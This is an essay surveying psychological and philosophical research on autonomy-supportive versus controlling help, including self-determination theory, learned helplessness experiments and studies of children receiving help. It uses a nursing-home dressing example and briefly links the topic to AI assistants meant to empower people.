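# Autonomy-supportive and controlling help: what studies of human care suggest about AI that aims to empower people

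## How psychologists distinguish supportive from controlling help

Autonomy-supportive help takes the person's own view seriously, gives reasons, offers real choice and avoids pressure. Controlling help pressures the person or directs them towards what the helper wants. Psychologists have studied the difference since about 1980, first in laboratories and classrooms and later in families, medicine and residential care, and they generally find that people do better when help supports their autonomy. Part of the current interest in the subject comes from artificial intelligence, where some researchers would like to build assistants that increase a person's formal empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the person's actions can carry about what happens next. Whether such an assistant would be a good helper depends largely on what good help is, which people who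 study human care have debated for decades.

A woman in a nursing home is buttoning her cardigan before breakfast. Her fingers are stiff, and after two minutes she is on the second of six buttons. Her carer can wait, suggest starting from the bottom, where the edges are easier to line up, or do the buttons if she asks. He can also take over by finishing the job while she is still trying. She will be ready for breakfast in a few minutes whichever he does, so we can't distinguish these kinds of help by their result. Nor can we distinguish them simply by who does the buttons, since he does the same thing with his hands whether or not she asks.

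### Autonomy and independence

Most research on this question starts from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) names three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Ryan and Deci consider these needs universal, though critics have disputed this for non-Western cultures, and they hold that thwarting any one of them does noticeable harm. A carer who takes over while a woman is doing up her buttons can thwart all three. He ignores what she is trying to do, gives her reason to doubt that she can still do it and, if he sighs, makes her feel like a burden.

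Autonomy is the need that outsiders most often misunderstand. Ryan and Deci define it as acting with a full sense of volition and endorsement. Its opposite is feeling compelled, whether by a reward, a threat or one's own guilt. For example, a woman might dress because a nurse has told her there is no breakfast until she does (external regulation), or because she would feel ashamed in front of others if she didn't (introjected regulation). She might also dress because she thinks it matters to look respectable (identified regulation), or because dressing properly fits with everything else she values (integrated regulation). Each of these reasons is more autonomous than the one before, but none requires her to enjoy getting dressed, since people can willingly do things they find dull.

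In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) say that a person with anorexia who abstains from food acts intentionally but under compulsion. They also say that a patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority is not acting autonomously until she has grasped the suggestion as her own solution.

These cases show that autonomy is different from control over outcomes. Psychologists already knew about learned helplessness, the passivity and distress that follow bad events a person could not control and that persist when control is available again. Deci and Ryan accepted this and added that having control is not enough. The person with anorexia, for example, has a good deal of control over what she eats. A measure of someone's influence over what happens next, such as formal empowerment, therefore does not measure autonomy,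 though influence and autonomy may often go together.

Autonomy also differs from independence. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) write that "whereas autonomy concerns volition, independence concerns nonreliance on others." Ryan and Deci say that people can be autonomously dependent on their partners. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan (2026) still took care to distinguish autonomy from independence, freedom and individualism.

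Some evidence suggests that the distinction holds among people who need a lot of help. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) covers 30 reports on people living in nursing homes, with 2,668 participants. Residents who experienced more autonomy also reported greater wellness (a pooled correlation of 0.33) and, in the five studies that measured it, were more willing to rely on the staff (0.39). If autonomy meant doing without other people, the second correlation should be negative. However, it cannot show which came first, and because Bradshaw and colleagues counted the satisfaction of all three needs as an experience of autonomy, some of it may only mean that residents who feel close to the staff are happy to rely on them. The residents' own words are at least as persuasive. "Of course I am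 dependent," one of them told an interviewer. "And that is a feeling of safety." Others had willingly given up certain tasks, such as preparing food, and did not miss them.

Researchers who study care often use the word "autonomy" differently, though. Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues (2020), in *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, reviewed 46 studies and defined autonomy as the right to decide without influence from others. By that definition, even the carer's tip about starting from the bottom could seem to interfere with autonomy. *Living with Uncertainty* (2013), a Swedish study of how older people make decisions, is closer to Ryan and Deci. It treats self-determination as deciding in accordance with one's own will, and independence as a matter of how one carries the decision out. The two are linked in practice. In a Belgian survey of 391 residents that Moilanen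 and colleagues include, those who could manage daily activities by themselves had more autonomy than those who could not, presumably because people who need help have to fit in with the helper's timetable. But a German survey of 560 residents found that people chose when to take an active part in decisions and when to leave them to somebody else. Everyday tasks like buttoning the cardigan matter here, because an American study in the same review found that residents had least control over grooming and eating.

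### What supportive help consists of

The most usable list of the components of supportive and controlling help comes from research on teaching. In *Why Teachers Adopt a Controlling Motivating Style Toward Students*, Reeve (2009) says that teachers support autonomy when they take the student's perspective, welcome the student's thoughts and feelings, and develop the student's capacity to direct their own work. Controlling teachers consider only their own perspective, intrude, and apply pressure. Reeve also names five pairs of behaviours, which apply fairly easily to dressing.

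| Behaviour | Supportive carer | Controlling carer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of motivation | Asks which cardigan she feels like wearing | Says there is no breakfast until she is dressed |
| Reasons | Mentions that the dining room is cold | Says only that she needs it on |
| Language | "You might find it easier from the bottom" | "You have to start from the bottom" |
| Time | Lets her go at her own pace | Hurries her, or reaches in |
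| Complaints | Agrees that the buttons are maddening | Tells her to stop grumbling |

Reeve is clear that people can have and voice a view about how someone should do something without being controlling. He gives the example of a child's grip on a pencil. A teacher who recommends a different grip is teaching. The same teacher becomes controlling by never asking why the child holds the pencil that way, taking it out of her hand, and telling her emphatically how to hold it. Two carers may likewise agree that the woman should start buttoning from the bottom, though one suggests it and the other moves her fingers aside.

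Pressure can also be subtle. One of Reeve's examples, "A good student would revise her paper, wouldn't she?", contains no order or threat, but a student who complies does so to avoid guilt or a loss of self-esteem. A carer could use the same kind of pressure to get someone to put on a cardigan.

Reeve's list does not include choice as a separate item, but others emphasize it, and it has experimental support. In one of the studies that Deci and Ryan reviewed in 1987, students who chose which puzzles to work on, and how long to spend on each, later showed more intrinsic interest in the puzzles than a matched group who had no choice. Rewards, deadlines and surveillance generally had the opposite effect. Deci and Ryan noticed that experimenters had found many more ways to control people than to support their autonomy. They thought this was to be expected, because people can impose control on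 others but can only make room for autonomy, which has to come from the person being helped.

Reeve counted 44 studies of teaching style, 21 of them experiments, and reports that virtually every one favoured autonomy support. He did not present the count as a meta-analysis, and it does not measure how much students benefit. The studies also concern students, who are supposed to be acquiring skills, whereas an eighty-five-year-old woman with arthritis may have no use for getting better at buttoning her clothes.

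Teachers often resist this advice because they fear chaos, and Reeve thinks they are confusing control with structure. Structure is clear information about what the helper expects and how the person can get there, such as goals, directions, rules and feedback. In the nursing home it might mean laying the clothes out in order and mentioning that breakfast is at half past eight. Patzak and Zhang (2025), writing about teachers, say that structure serves the need for competence and autonomy support serves the need for autonomy. For *Engaging students in learning activities* (2010), Jang, Reeve and Deci sent trained observers into 133 American high school classrooms. They found that teachers who supported autonomy more also provided more structure, the opposite of what one would expect if structure were a kind of control. So leaving someone alone with a cardigan she can't work out is not supportive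 help, even if nobody is pressuring her.

Researchers disagree about whether support and control are two ends of one scale. Reeve treats them as opposites. Tanaka, Tamura and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting*, say that they are separate dimensions and that some parents do a lot of both. When they gave a questionnaire to 408 Japanese mothers and their adolescent children, the support and control items fell into two groups. Treating the two as separate also seems more realistic for care, since a carer could kindly explain why someone's cardigan has to be on by half past eight and then do it up for them.

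Mothers and children in that study agreed only weakly to moderately about how the mothers behaved, so it is unclear whose account to believe. Deci and Ryan argue that the meaning the recipient gives to an event is what counts. A carer who sincerely thinks he is patient may therefore not be the best judge of how he behaves.

### Manner, motive and form

"Supportive" and "controlling" describe the manner of help, which people tend to confuse with the helper's motive and the form the help takes.

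A helper's motive is autonomous when he helps willingly, and controlled when he helps because of pressure, guilt or a reward. In *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience*, Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan (2010) had people read scenarios in which someone helped them, with hints about why. Readers felt more grateful to willing helpers than to those who acted from inner pressure. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) likewise describe people as sensitive to whether others act willingly. But a willing helper can still be controlling, and a reluctant one can be supportive. A carer who loves his work may, out of goodwill, put on residents' cardigans for them, while one who is impatient for his shift to end may give them time to do it themselves because the rules require it.

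Helpers' motives do affect how they help. Reeve describes an experiment in which researchers told some teachers that they were responsible for making sure students performed up to standards. Those teachers gave more directives and criticism, and left less room for students' input, than teachers who weren't told this. A second study found the same result with fourth-grade teachers in real classrooms. Observers in that study rated the controlling teachers as more competent, although their pupils performed worse. A manager who sees one carer briskly fastening buttons and another standing with his hands at his sides could easily make the same mistake.

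The form of help depends on what the helper supplies. Direct help supplies the answer or does the task, while indirect help gives a hint or a method so that the person can do it. Indirect help is often supportive in a classroom, but in the nursing home direct help can be supportive and indirect help controlling. Doing up the woman's buttons when she asks is direct, supportive help. Refusing, saying she needs the practice, and coaching her through all six is indirect help, and a carer could make it thoroughly controlling. The usual worry about direct help is that it becomes overprotection, which is help or restriction beyond what the person's condition or age calls for.

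The social psychologist Arie Nadler puts much more weight on the form help takes. In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, Nadler (2002) distinguished autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help, which gives them the full solution. In his account, giving tools treats the recipients as able to contribute, while giving the full solution treats them as unable to and leaves them needing help again next time. A group with higher status may therefore prefer to give solutions, since this preserves or widens its lead. Members of the lower-status group will accept if they regard the hierarchy as legitimate and stable, because the solution is useful and the dependence has little downside for them. If they regard the hierarchy as illegitimate and open to change, they will tend to refuse help or take only the tools.

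Nadler allowed that people help out of altruism and empathy as well as for reasons of power. He confined his account to situations where people have their group membership in mind, and he said that his hypotheses still awaited direct tests. His evidence in 2002 was suggestive, such as a study in which Canadians opposed autonomy-oriented help for immigrants whom they saw as economic competitors. Others have since used the model. Becker, Ksenofontov and colleagues, in *Antecedents and consequences of autonomy- and dependency-oriented help toward refugees*, found among 143 Germans that paternalistic beliefs were associated with dependency-oriented help. Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, studied the motives that people infer behind each kind. None of this work is about nursing homes, but staff and residents are plainly two groups of unequal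 power, and some of the residents in Bradshaw and colleagues' review described the staff in those terms, including one who said that everything "has to go according to their rules".

Nadler's "autonomy" is closer to what Ryan and Deci would call independence. He would class buttoning the cardigan at the woman's request as dependency-oriented help, while they might consider it fully supportive. Both views are partly right. A surgeon whose nurse ties his gown also receives a full solution, and nobody thinks less of him, because he is obviously in charge. The woman in the nursing home cannot count on people seeing her that way, so a carer who does things for her, even at her request, has to be more careful about how they do them.

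### Respectful help

So far we have distinguished good help from bad by what it does to people and how it feels to them. Philosophers have another objection to the carer who takes over, which would hold even if the woman came to no harm.

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes autonomy as a benefit, something that makes a person's life go better, from autonomy as a claim that she can make on others. He gives the example of parents who want their daughter to eat her broccoli. When she is a small child, they may give her protests little or no weight in themselves and decide based on her welfare. When she comes home in middle age, even urging her to eat it over her protests is objectionable. The parents might count making her own choices among the things that are good for her and still conclude that she would be better off eating the broccoli. Darwall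 thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but his objection does not depend on that. Even if they were right, the decision would be hers to make. He calls paternalism of this sort "primarily a failure of respect" and cites Seanna Shiffrin, who locates the problem in one person's substituting their own judgement for another's.

Respectful help, on this view, treats the person's own judgement about their life as having authority, whether or not this also makes them better off. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) argues that a carer can do what the woman wants because she wants it and still not respect her. A carer might weigh her wish along with the time, the cold and the state of her fingers, and do what she wants today only because her wish just tips the balance, in which case the carer has still made the decision for her.

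Darwall draws a conclusion that matters for any plan to measure and increase people's autonomy. Suppose a carer could override one resident in such a shocking way that a colleague who saw it would refrain from overriding another. If autonomy were only a good to be increased, neither course would be better, since one resident loses out either way. But the first resident has a claim against this particular carer, which gives the carer a reason to leave her alone beyond any effect on total autonomy.

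Findings about well-being therefore cannot by themselves settle what is respectful. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall treats autonomy as part of well-being, yet he acknowledges the widespread view that a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment even when the treatment would clearly be in the patient's best interest. We can learn what to want for someone we care about from research of the kind that Reeve and Bradshaw and colleagues summarise, but not what she is entitled to insist on. If a trial found that care home residents live longer when carers do up their cardigans, a carer would have a good reason to offer help but would still not be entitled to push a resident's hands away.

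Even a resident's sincere report that she feels autonomous doesn't fully establish that her carer's help is supportive. Suppose he falsely tells her that the cardigan is in the wash and brings the fleece with the zip, which she puts on willingly and without feeling any pressure. He has made the decision for her, but a questionnaire about autonomy support would probably not detect a problem.

Nobody in this literature thinks that a person's authority over her own life is unlimited. Darwall qualifies it with "within certain limits", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a basic kind of autonomy, broad enough to include most adults, as a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Bradshaw and colleagues allow that some control may be appropriate where residents have limited cognitive or physical capacities. Residents and their families may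 accept it too. Moilanen and colleagues describe a Norwegian study, based on interviews with 35 older people and focus groups with 60 relatives, in which half of the respondents accepted coercion in nursing homes and believed that the staff acted in the patient's best interest. This acceptance is hard to interpret, because trust and resignation could sound much the same in an interview. A person can reasonably decide to trust the staff, and that judgement deserves the same respect as any other. But in another study that Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed, residents put up with their treatment because they depended on the staff and were afraid of seeming to whine.

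## Experiments on events people cannot control

Some of the residents who put up with poor treatment may have learned that objecting changes nothing. Psychologists discovered this kind of learning by accident. According to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania had been teaching dogs that a tone meant an electric shock. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shock in a different apparatus, although they only had to jump over a barrier. Overmier and Seligman (1967) gave dogs shocks without the tone, saw the same failure, and speculated that the dogs had learned to be helpless.

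But a dog might also become passive because the shocks had injured or exhausted it, or because it had got used to them. To show that lack of control was responsible, researchers had to give two dogs the same shocks and let only one dog stop the shocks.

### The three-group design

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, used three groups of eight dogs. On the first day they strapped the dogs in two groups into a hammock and gave each dog 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Dogs in the escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group had taken, on average, to end the corresponding one. The third group had no shocks.

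A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping afterwards. If the dog didn't jump, the trial stopped after a minute.

| Group | First day | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 | Average time to jump |
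|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Shocks they could end | 0 of 8 | 2.6 | 27 seconds |
| Yoked | The same shocks, with no way to end them | 6 of 8 | 7.3 | 48 seconds |
| No shock | Nothing | 1 of 8 | 2.3 | 26 seconds |

The escape and yoked groups received the same number of shocks, with the same strength and average duration. Injury, exhaustion or getting used to shock should therefore have affected both groups, but only the yoked dogs had trouble escaping. The group without shocks provides a baseline for telling whether the yoked dogs were worse than normal at escaping or the escape group was better than normal after a day's practice.

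These groups were small, and Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panels, which could have biased the results in the escape group's favor. They later tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally. Nine years later, in their review *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reported that about two thirds of some 150 dogs became helpless after inescapable shock, while the rest seemed completely normal.

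Seligman and Maier also found that experience of control could protect a dog. Nine dogs learned to escape shocks by jumping the barrier before they went into the hammock for shocks they could not stop. In the hammock they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this experience did, and afterwards they escaped normally. Another nine dogs first had shocks in the box that they could not end by jumping. These dogs gained no protection, so being familiar with the box was evidently not enough.

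Helpless dogs could recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced dogs to make the movement that ended the shock. Maier and Seligman describe how the experimenter dragged three of them back and forth on long leashes, between 20 and 50 times, until they began to cross by themselves. This treatment was not autonomy-supportive, but it taught the dogs that moving ended the shock.

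### Contingency

Psychologists describe what the yoked dogs lacked as contingency, which is how much an outcome depends on what someone does. Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities, and the difference between them measures the contingency:

contingency = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if the person does not act)

Suppose a carer dresses everyone who isn't ready at 8:15. A woman has a 95% chance of wearing her cardigan by 8:30 whether or not she has been trying to put it on, so the contingency between trying and being dressed is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Another carer helps her only if she asks. She then has a 95% chance of being dressed by 8:30 if she asks and a 15% chance if she doesn't, so the contingency between asking and being dressed is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. She has this influence even if the carer fastens every button, so contingency, like autonomy, is compatible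 with relying on other people.

Maier and Seligman call an outcome uncontrollable only when nothing the person does or refrains from doing makes any difference to it. An outcome can therefore be controllable even if its contingency on one particular act is zero. The woman whose efforts with the buttons make no difference may still be able to send the carer away. Contingency can also be negative, as when carers give residents more attention for being dependent. This is also a kind of control, because a resident can get attention by not trying.

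A person can control an outcome without having autonomy, so high contingency isn't necessarily a sign of good help. For example, a carer who tells a woman she can't have breakfast until she is dressed has raised the contingency between dressing and breakfast to 1.

People can also be wrong about whether their actions affect what happens. Maier and Seligman describe experiments by Glass and Singer, who made students listen to a loud mixture of speech and office machines. Some students had a button that they believed would stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them to avoid using it. None of them pressed it, yet they did as well on later tasks as students who could turn the noise off. A call bell may likewise reassure a resident who never rings it, and a disconnected bell would presumably reassure her just as well until she needed it.

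### Students, noise and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974) repeated the three-group experiment with people, using loud noise instead of shock. People who had been unable to stop the noise were later worse at escaping it by moving a knob, even though the knob worked. People also did worse if they were told that the task was a matter of chance, or if they generally believed that events were outside their control.

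Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether helplessness would carry over from one kind of task to another. They divided 96 students into four experiments, each with three groups of eight. In two of the experiments, the students heard an unpleasant tone 45 times. One group could end it by pressing a button four times, one had a button that did nothing, and one simply listened. In the other two experiments, students looked at cards with patterns on them and tried to work out which feature the experimenter had chosen as correct. For one group there was no correct feature, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. All the students then either tried to solve 20 anagrams, which had their letters scrambled in the same order, or heard a tone they could stop with a knob.

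Students who had been unable to stop the tone did worse on most measures, both with the knob and with the anagrams. Students who had been given unsolvable problems also did worse with the knob, but at first the problems had no significant effect on their performance with the anagrams. Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with 24 new students, using four problems instead of three, and found a significant effect. A reader may reasonably give that result less weight than the other three.

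It is also unclear whether these students had given up. They reported trying as hard as everybody else before and during the test, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of motivation. They may have been trying the wrong things, such as looking for complicated rules after a set of problems that had no rule. In a later experiment, *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, people who received feedback unrelated to their answers became more anxious, depressed and hostile but did no worse on the next task. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that their students saw both tasks as part of one experiment, and said they did not know whether any helplessness continued outside the laboratory.

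### How the theory changed

According to the original theory, animals and people learn that their actions make no difference and expect this to continue, so they try less and are slower to notice when an action does work. This turned out to be too simple for people. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976), in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, gave depressed and non-depressed students solvable problems, unsolvable problems or none, followed by anagrams. Depressed students who blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence did much better. Failure apparently made people helpless only if it also lowered their belief in their own competence.

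Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, therefore revised the theory to include how people explain what happens to them. A person may see a cause as internal or external, stable or unstable, and global or specific (summarised in Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*). A woman who can't manage her buttons might blame a badly made cardigan, an external and specific cause. She might blame the stiffness in her fingers this morning, which is internal but may pass. Or she might conclude that she is too old to look after herself, which is internal, stable and global, and would give her a reason to stop trying at many things. Abramson and colleagues also accepted that expecting to have no control is not enough to make someone depressed.

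In a second and more drastic change, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in 2016, as described in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues, 2021). On the new account, passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events and doesn't have to be learned. Animals and people learn that they have control, and this learning holds the passivity back.

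The 1967 results in the table above fit both accounts, so they cannot show which is right. Under the old account, the yoked dogs did badly because only they had learned that nothing they did would stop the shocks. Under the new one, the shocks would have made both shocked groups passive, but the escape dogs did well because they had learned that they could stop them. The dogs that received no shocks had no passivity to overcome.

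Evidence from rats' brains eventually favoured the new explanation. Baratta and colleagues explain that shock excites serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, and that strong activity in these cells causes the later passivity and fear. If a rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, part of its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits these cells. When researchers silenced this prefrontal area, rats still learned to turn the wheel but later behaved as though they had had no control. Rats that had no control over the shock later escaped well if researchers had activated the same area.

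The new account also explains why helplessness often wears off. Dogs first tested 48 hours after the shocks, rather than 24, behaved normally, which fits temporary oversensitivity in the brain better than a learned lesson about the world. But dogs that had already failed in the box often still failed a week later. Protection from earlier control can last much longer, and in one experiment rats that had control in adolescence were still protected as adults. Most of this work used male rats. In female rats, control over shock gave no protection unless the researchers also altered how the rats' brains learned the wheel-turning response, and nobody knows whether there is a parallel in people.

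The human evidence is more limited. Wade‐Bohleber and colleagues scanned 25 healthy adults and found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when participants expected to influence how long a sound would last than when they expected no influence. The participants had no actual influence in either case. The researchers describe earlier human findings as partly contradictory.

Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, tested whether regaining control would get people to try again. On each trial, 22 adults chose between trying to avoid an unpleasant tone and giving up. Giving up always brought two seconds of the tone, a failed attempt brought four, and a successful one brought none. At first, no attempt succeeded, and by the third of the four rounds people were trying on an average of 9.1 out of 16 trials. In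 the last round, about half of their attempts worked, and they tried on an average of 14.6 trials, though one person stayed passive throughout.

Giving up was sensible while attempts never worked, because it halved the noise, so the early decline in attempts shows accurate learning at least as much as helplessness. Once attempts succeeded half the time, trying led to about two seconds of noise on average, the same as giving up, yet nearly everyone preferred to try. They may have liked having some control, or they may have hoped to improve, since they had been told that success depended on pressing at the right moment. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, and no comparison group stayed without control, so we can't be sure that regaining control caused the whole increase in attempts. People whose attempts increased more also had more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex,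 but Wang and Delgado found this link in an exploratory analysis, after finding nothing there in their planned comparison.

### Uncontrollable good outcomes

A carer who dresses someone is usually providing something that person wants, so we need to know what happens when good things arrive regardless of what people do. Seligman and Maier raised this question at the end of their 1967 paper. Baratta and colleagues recall predicting from the original theory that free food would interfere with learning just as inescapable shock did, because at the time they saw helplessness purely as a matter of learning and did not think stress was important.

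Some animal experiments supported the prediction. Maier and Seligman describe a 1973 study by Engberg and colleagues in which some pigeons learned to press a treadle for food, others got food whatever they did, and a third group had only a little experience with the feeder. The experimenters then lit a key just before food arrived, which normally leads pigeons to start pecking it. The pigeons that had pressed a treadle for food were the quickest to start pecking, and those that had got food regardless were the slowest.

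Critics pointed out that pigeons peck a lit key largely because they associate it with food, not because pecking earns them any, so key-pecking was a poor test of whether they had stopped trying. The birds given free food may also have formed a habit of standing by the feeder. Welker answered part of this criticism in 1974 with a test in which pigeons had to press a treadle to be fed. Birds used to free food were again slower to learn, and the difference was larger when each meal took three presses. This is probably the best evidence that unearned rewards can interfere with learning to earn them. But the birds were only slower to learn, whereas most of the dogs had failed altogether. It also seems reasonable for a bird to wait at first by a feeder that has always provided free food.

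The evidence from people is weaker than it looks. Maier and Seligman cite the unsolvable problems as a case of "uncontrollable reward", because the chance of hearing "correct" was the same whatever the student said. But the experimenter called half of the answers incorrect and rejected every rule that students in that group proposed, so the students experienced repeated failure. To resemble too much help, an experiment would need to give students repeated successes that they had done nothing to bring about. Neither Hiroto and Seligman nor Klein and colleagues tried that. Maier and Seligman also warned that many of the experiments on how far helplessness spreads could be interpreted in other ways.

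### From the laboratory to care

These experiments establish, at least for dogs and male rats, that the same events can affect an animal quite differently depending on whether it controls them. Whether too much help makes people helpless is a separate question, and the answer partly depends on which version of the theory one accepts.

According to the original version of the theory, a woman whose carers dress her every morning, whatever she does, learns that her actions don't matter and should become more passive as a result. The newer version, in which passivity follows prolonged adversity, gives much less reason to expect this, because being dressed by someone else is not much of an adversity. Too much help might still do harm by leaving people without practice at controlling unpleasant events. Activating the prefrontal area in rats gave them lasting protection only if they were receiving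 shocks at the time, and Baratta and colleagues infer that a person who experiences only good events may not be able to build up resilience to bad ones. They acknowledge that this is speculation. If they are right, someone could do well under a very attentive carer and struggle only when the carer left, which a survey of residents' satisfaction would not detect.

People also interpret help, which makes the animal experiments a poor guide. A dog in a hammock presumably has no explanation for why the panel doesn't work. A woman whose carer finishes her buttons every morning may decide that he is in a hurry, that he thinks she can't do it, or that she really can't. The 1978 revision suggests that the last of these is the one to worry about. But Klein and colleagues studied people who failed, so applying their findings here means assuming that succeeding through someone else's efforts can undermine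 a person's confidence in the same way. Experiments in which children give up sooner after an adult takes over are more direct evidence.

The laboratory work applies best to the parts of care that are themselves unpleasant. Staff may wash, lift or hurry residents at times the residents didn't choose. A resident who says "stop" and finds that nobody ever does is in much the same position as a yoked dog, even if the wash is good for her. Even for this kind of care, we can't infer from the experiments how large the effect would be after years in a nursing home, because they lasted hours or days and most of the people in them were young and healthy.

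These experiments do give some guidance on how to recognise helplessness. A resident who lets the carer do her buttons may have given up, or she may prefer to save her energy for something else, like the residents in the previous section who willingly handed over certain tasks. By definition, learned helplessness persists when control is available again. To tell which is true, the carer would have to give her enough time and a cardigan she can manage, make sure she knows he will wait, and see whether she tries. If she still asks him to do it, he would have to find out why before calling her helpless.

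## Experiments on receiving help

Psychologists have finished a task for some four- and five-year-olds but not for others, then given every child a new task and timed how long each one kept trying. Related experiments have varied whether the helper gives an answer or a hint, how the helper talks, and whether the help is willing. These experiments can show what help does to people because the researchers decide who gets which kind. Surveys of protective parents cannot show this, since parents may be protective because their children are already struggling.

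### Taking over

*Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (Leonard, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with young children. Each child worked on puzzles with an adult nearby, in one of three groups of 30. In the first group the adult took over, saying, "Hmm…this is hard, why don't I just do it for you". In the second the adult taught the child how to do the puzzle, and in the third the adult did not intervene. Each child then tried to open a box that was impossible to open.

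Children gave up on the box sooner if an adult had taken over their puzzles than if an adult had taught them. The taught children did no better than those whose adult had not intervened. This suggests the difference arose because taking over discouraged children, not because teaching encouraged them. But with only 30 children in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it may have missed a modest benefit from teaching.

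Leonard and colleagues also tried presenting taking over as taking turns, but this did not make it less discouraging. If this result applies to adults, then when a carer says "my turn now" and reaches for the third button, the reaching matters more than the words, even though he may feel that he has made dressing a shared activity.

The children may have given up because they concluded that they were no good at this kind of task, which is the kind of explanation that the 1978 revision of helplessness theory treats as dangerous. But they may instead have learned to expect help from adults. If an adult finishes a child's puzzle when she gets stuck, she can reasonably expect one to open her box too, and stopping early is then no more a sign of helplessness than a pigeon's waiting by a feeder that has always provided food. The difference would matter in a nursing home. A resident who has lost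 confidence that she can do up her buttons will probably struggle on her carer's day off, while one who has only got used to waiting for him will start on them herself when he doesn't come.

Persistence is also a little odd as a measure of success when the task is impossible, since the children who gave up first wasted the least time. Researchers have a good reason to use impossible tasks: a child who succeeds has to stop, and they want to know how long she would have kept trying. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the discouraged children would have failed to open an ordinary box.

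### Answers and hints

Teachers and parents are often told to give a child a hint rather than the answer, so that the child still has something to do. According to Nadler's account of helping, a hint also implies that the child is capable, while the full answer implies that she isn't. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments on whether children feel this difference, with a total of 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine.

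Each child did six puzzles on a computer, choosing the missing piece of a pattern. The computer reported three right answers and three wrong ones, however well the child had done. The child then heard that a researcher would look at the answers and decide whether she needed help. Half a minute later, she heard that the researcher had decided she needed "the correct answer", "a hint" or "no help", though the choice was random. For the seventh puzzle, children given the answer heard that the right piece was the one with the circle at the bottom. Children given a hint heard that each shape should appear three times, and that they could look for one that didn't. Children given no help just did the puzzle. Afterwards, the children rated themselves and the test on six-point scales.

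The table shows how the children who got help differed from those who got none, with the three experiments pooled.

| Measure | After the correct answer | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking they were good at the test | 0.32 points lower | 0.29 points lower |
| Liking the test | 0.24 points lower | 0.10 points lower (not significant) |
| Finding the test easy | 0.15 points lower (not significant) | 0.14 points lower (not significant) |
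| Thinking they needed help | 0.81 points higher | 0.72 points higher |
| Misreporting what help they had received | 26%, against 5% with no help | 12%, against 5% with no help |

Hints therefore discouraged children about as much as answers did. The effect on how children rated their own ability was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on how much help they thought they needed was about twice as large.

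In the two experiments that asked about this, children did like getting the answer less than getting a hint or no help, rating it 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than either. They were also more likely to deny it. Of the 202 children who had received the answer, 21 said they had received a hint and 32 said they had received no help at all. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that these children were ashamed, but they did not measure shame. Some may have been about to choose the piece with the circle anyway, and honestly felt that nobody had helped them.

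Results varied more between the experiments than the pooled figures suggest. In the first, with 251 children at a science museum in Amsterdam, both kinds of help lowered children's opinion of their own ability. The second, with 194 children on video calls, found no effect on this or on any other outcome in the table except misreporting. The third, with 174 children back at the museum, found no significant difference in how good children thought they were at the puzzles. The children then chose four times between an easy puzzle and a hard one that would teach them more. Those who had received either kind of help chose the hard puzzle an average of about 0.75 fewer times than those who had received none.

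Sierksma and Brummelman blame the disappointing second experiment on the video calls and the pandemic. Neither explanation is entirely convincing, because the first experiment also took place during the pandemic, in July and August 2020, and its children also received help through a laptop. But the children on video calls could see themselves on screen and may have wanted to look confident.

Help had no detectable effect on persistence in the two experiments that measured it. Children who had received help spent about as long on an unsolvable puzzle as the others did. Sierksma and Brummelman point out that the experimenter at the museum was not there in person, so the children had no reason to expect someone to step in. The lack of an effect therefore gives weak support to the idea that the children with the box were waiting for an adult to open it. The support is weak because those children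 were also three or four years younger and had watched an adult finish their puzzles, which is more intrusive than hearing one answer through headphones.

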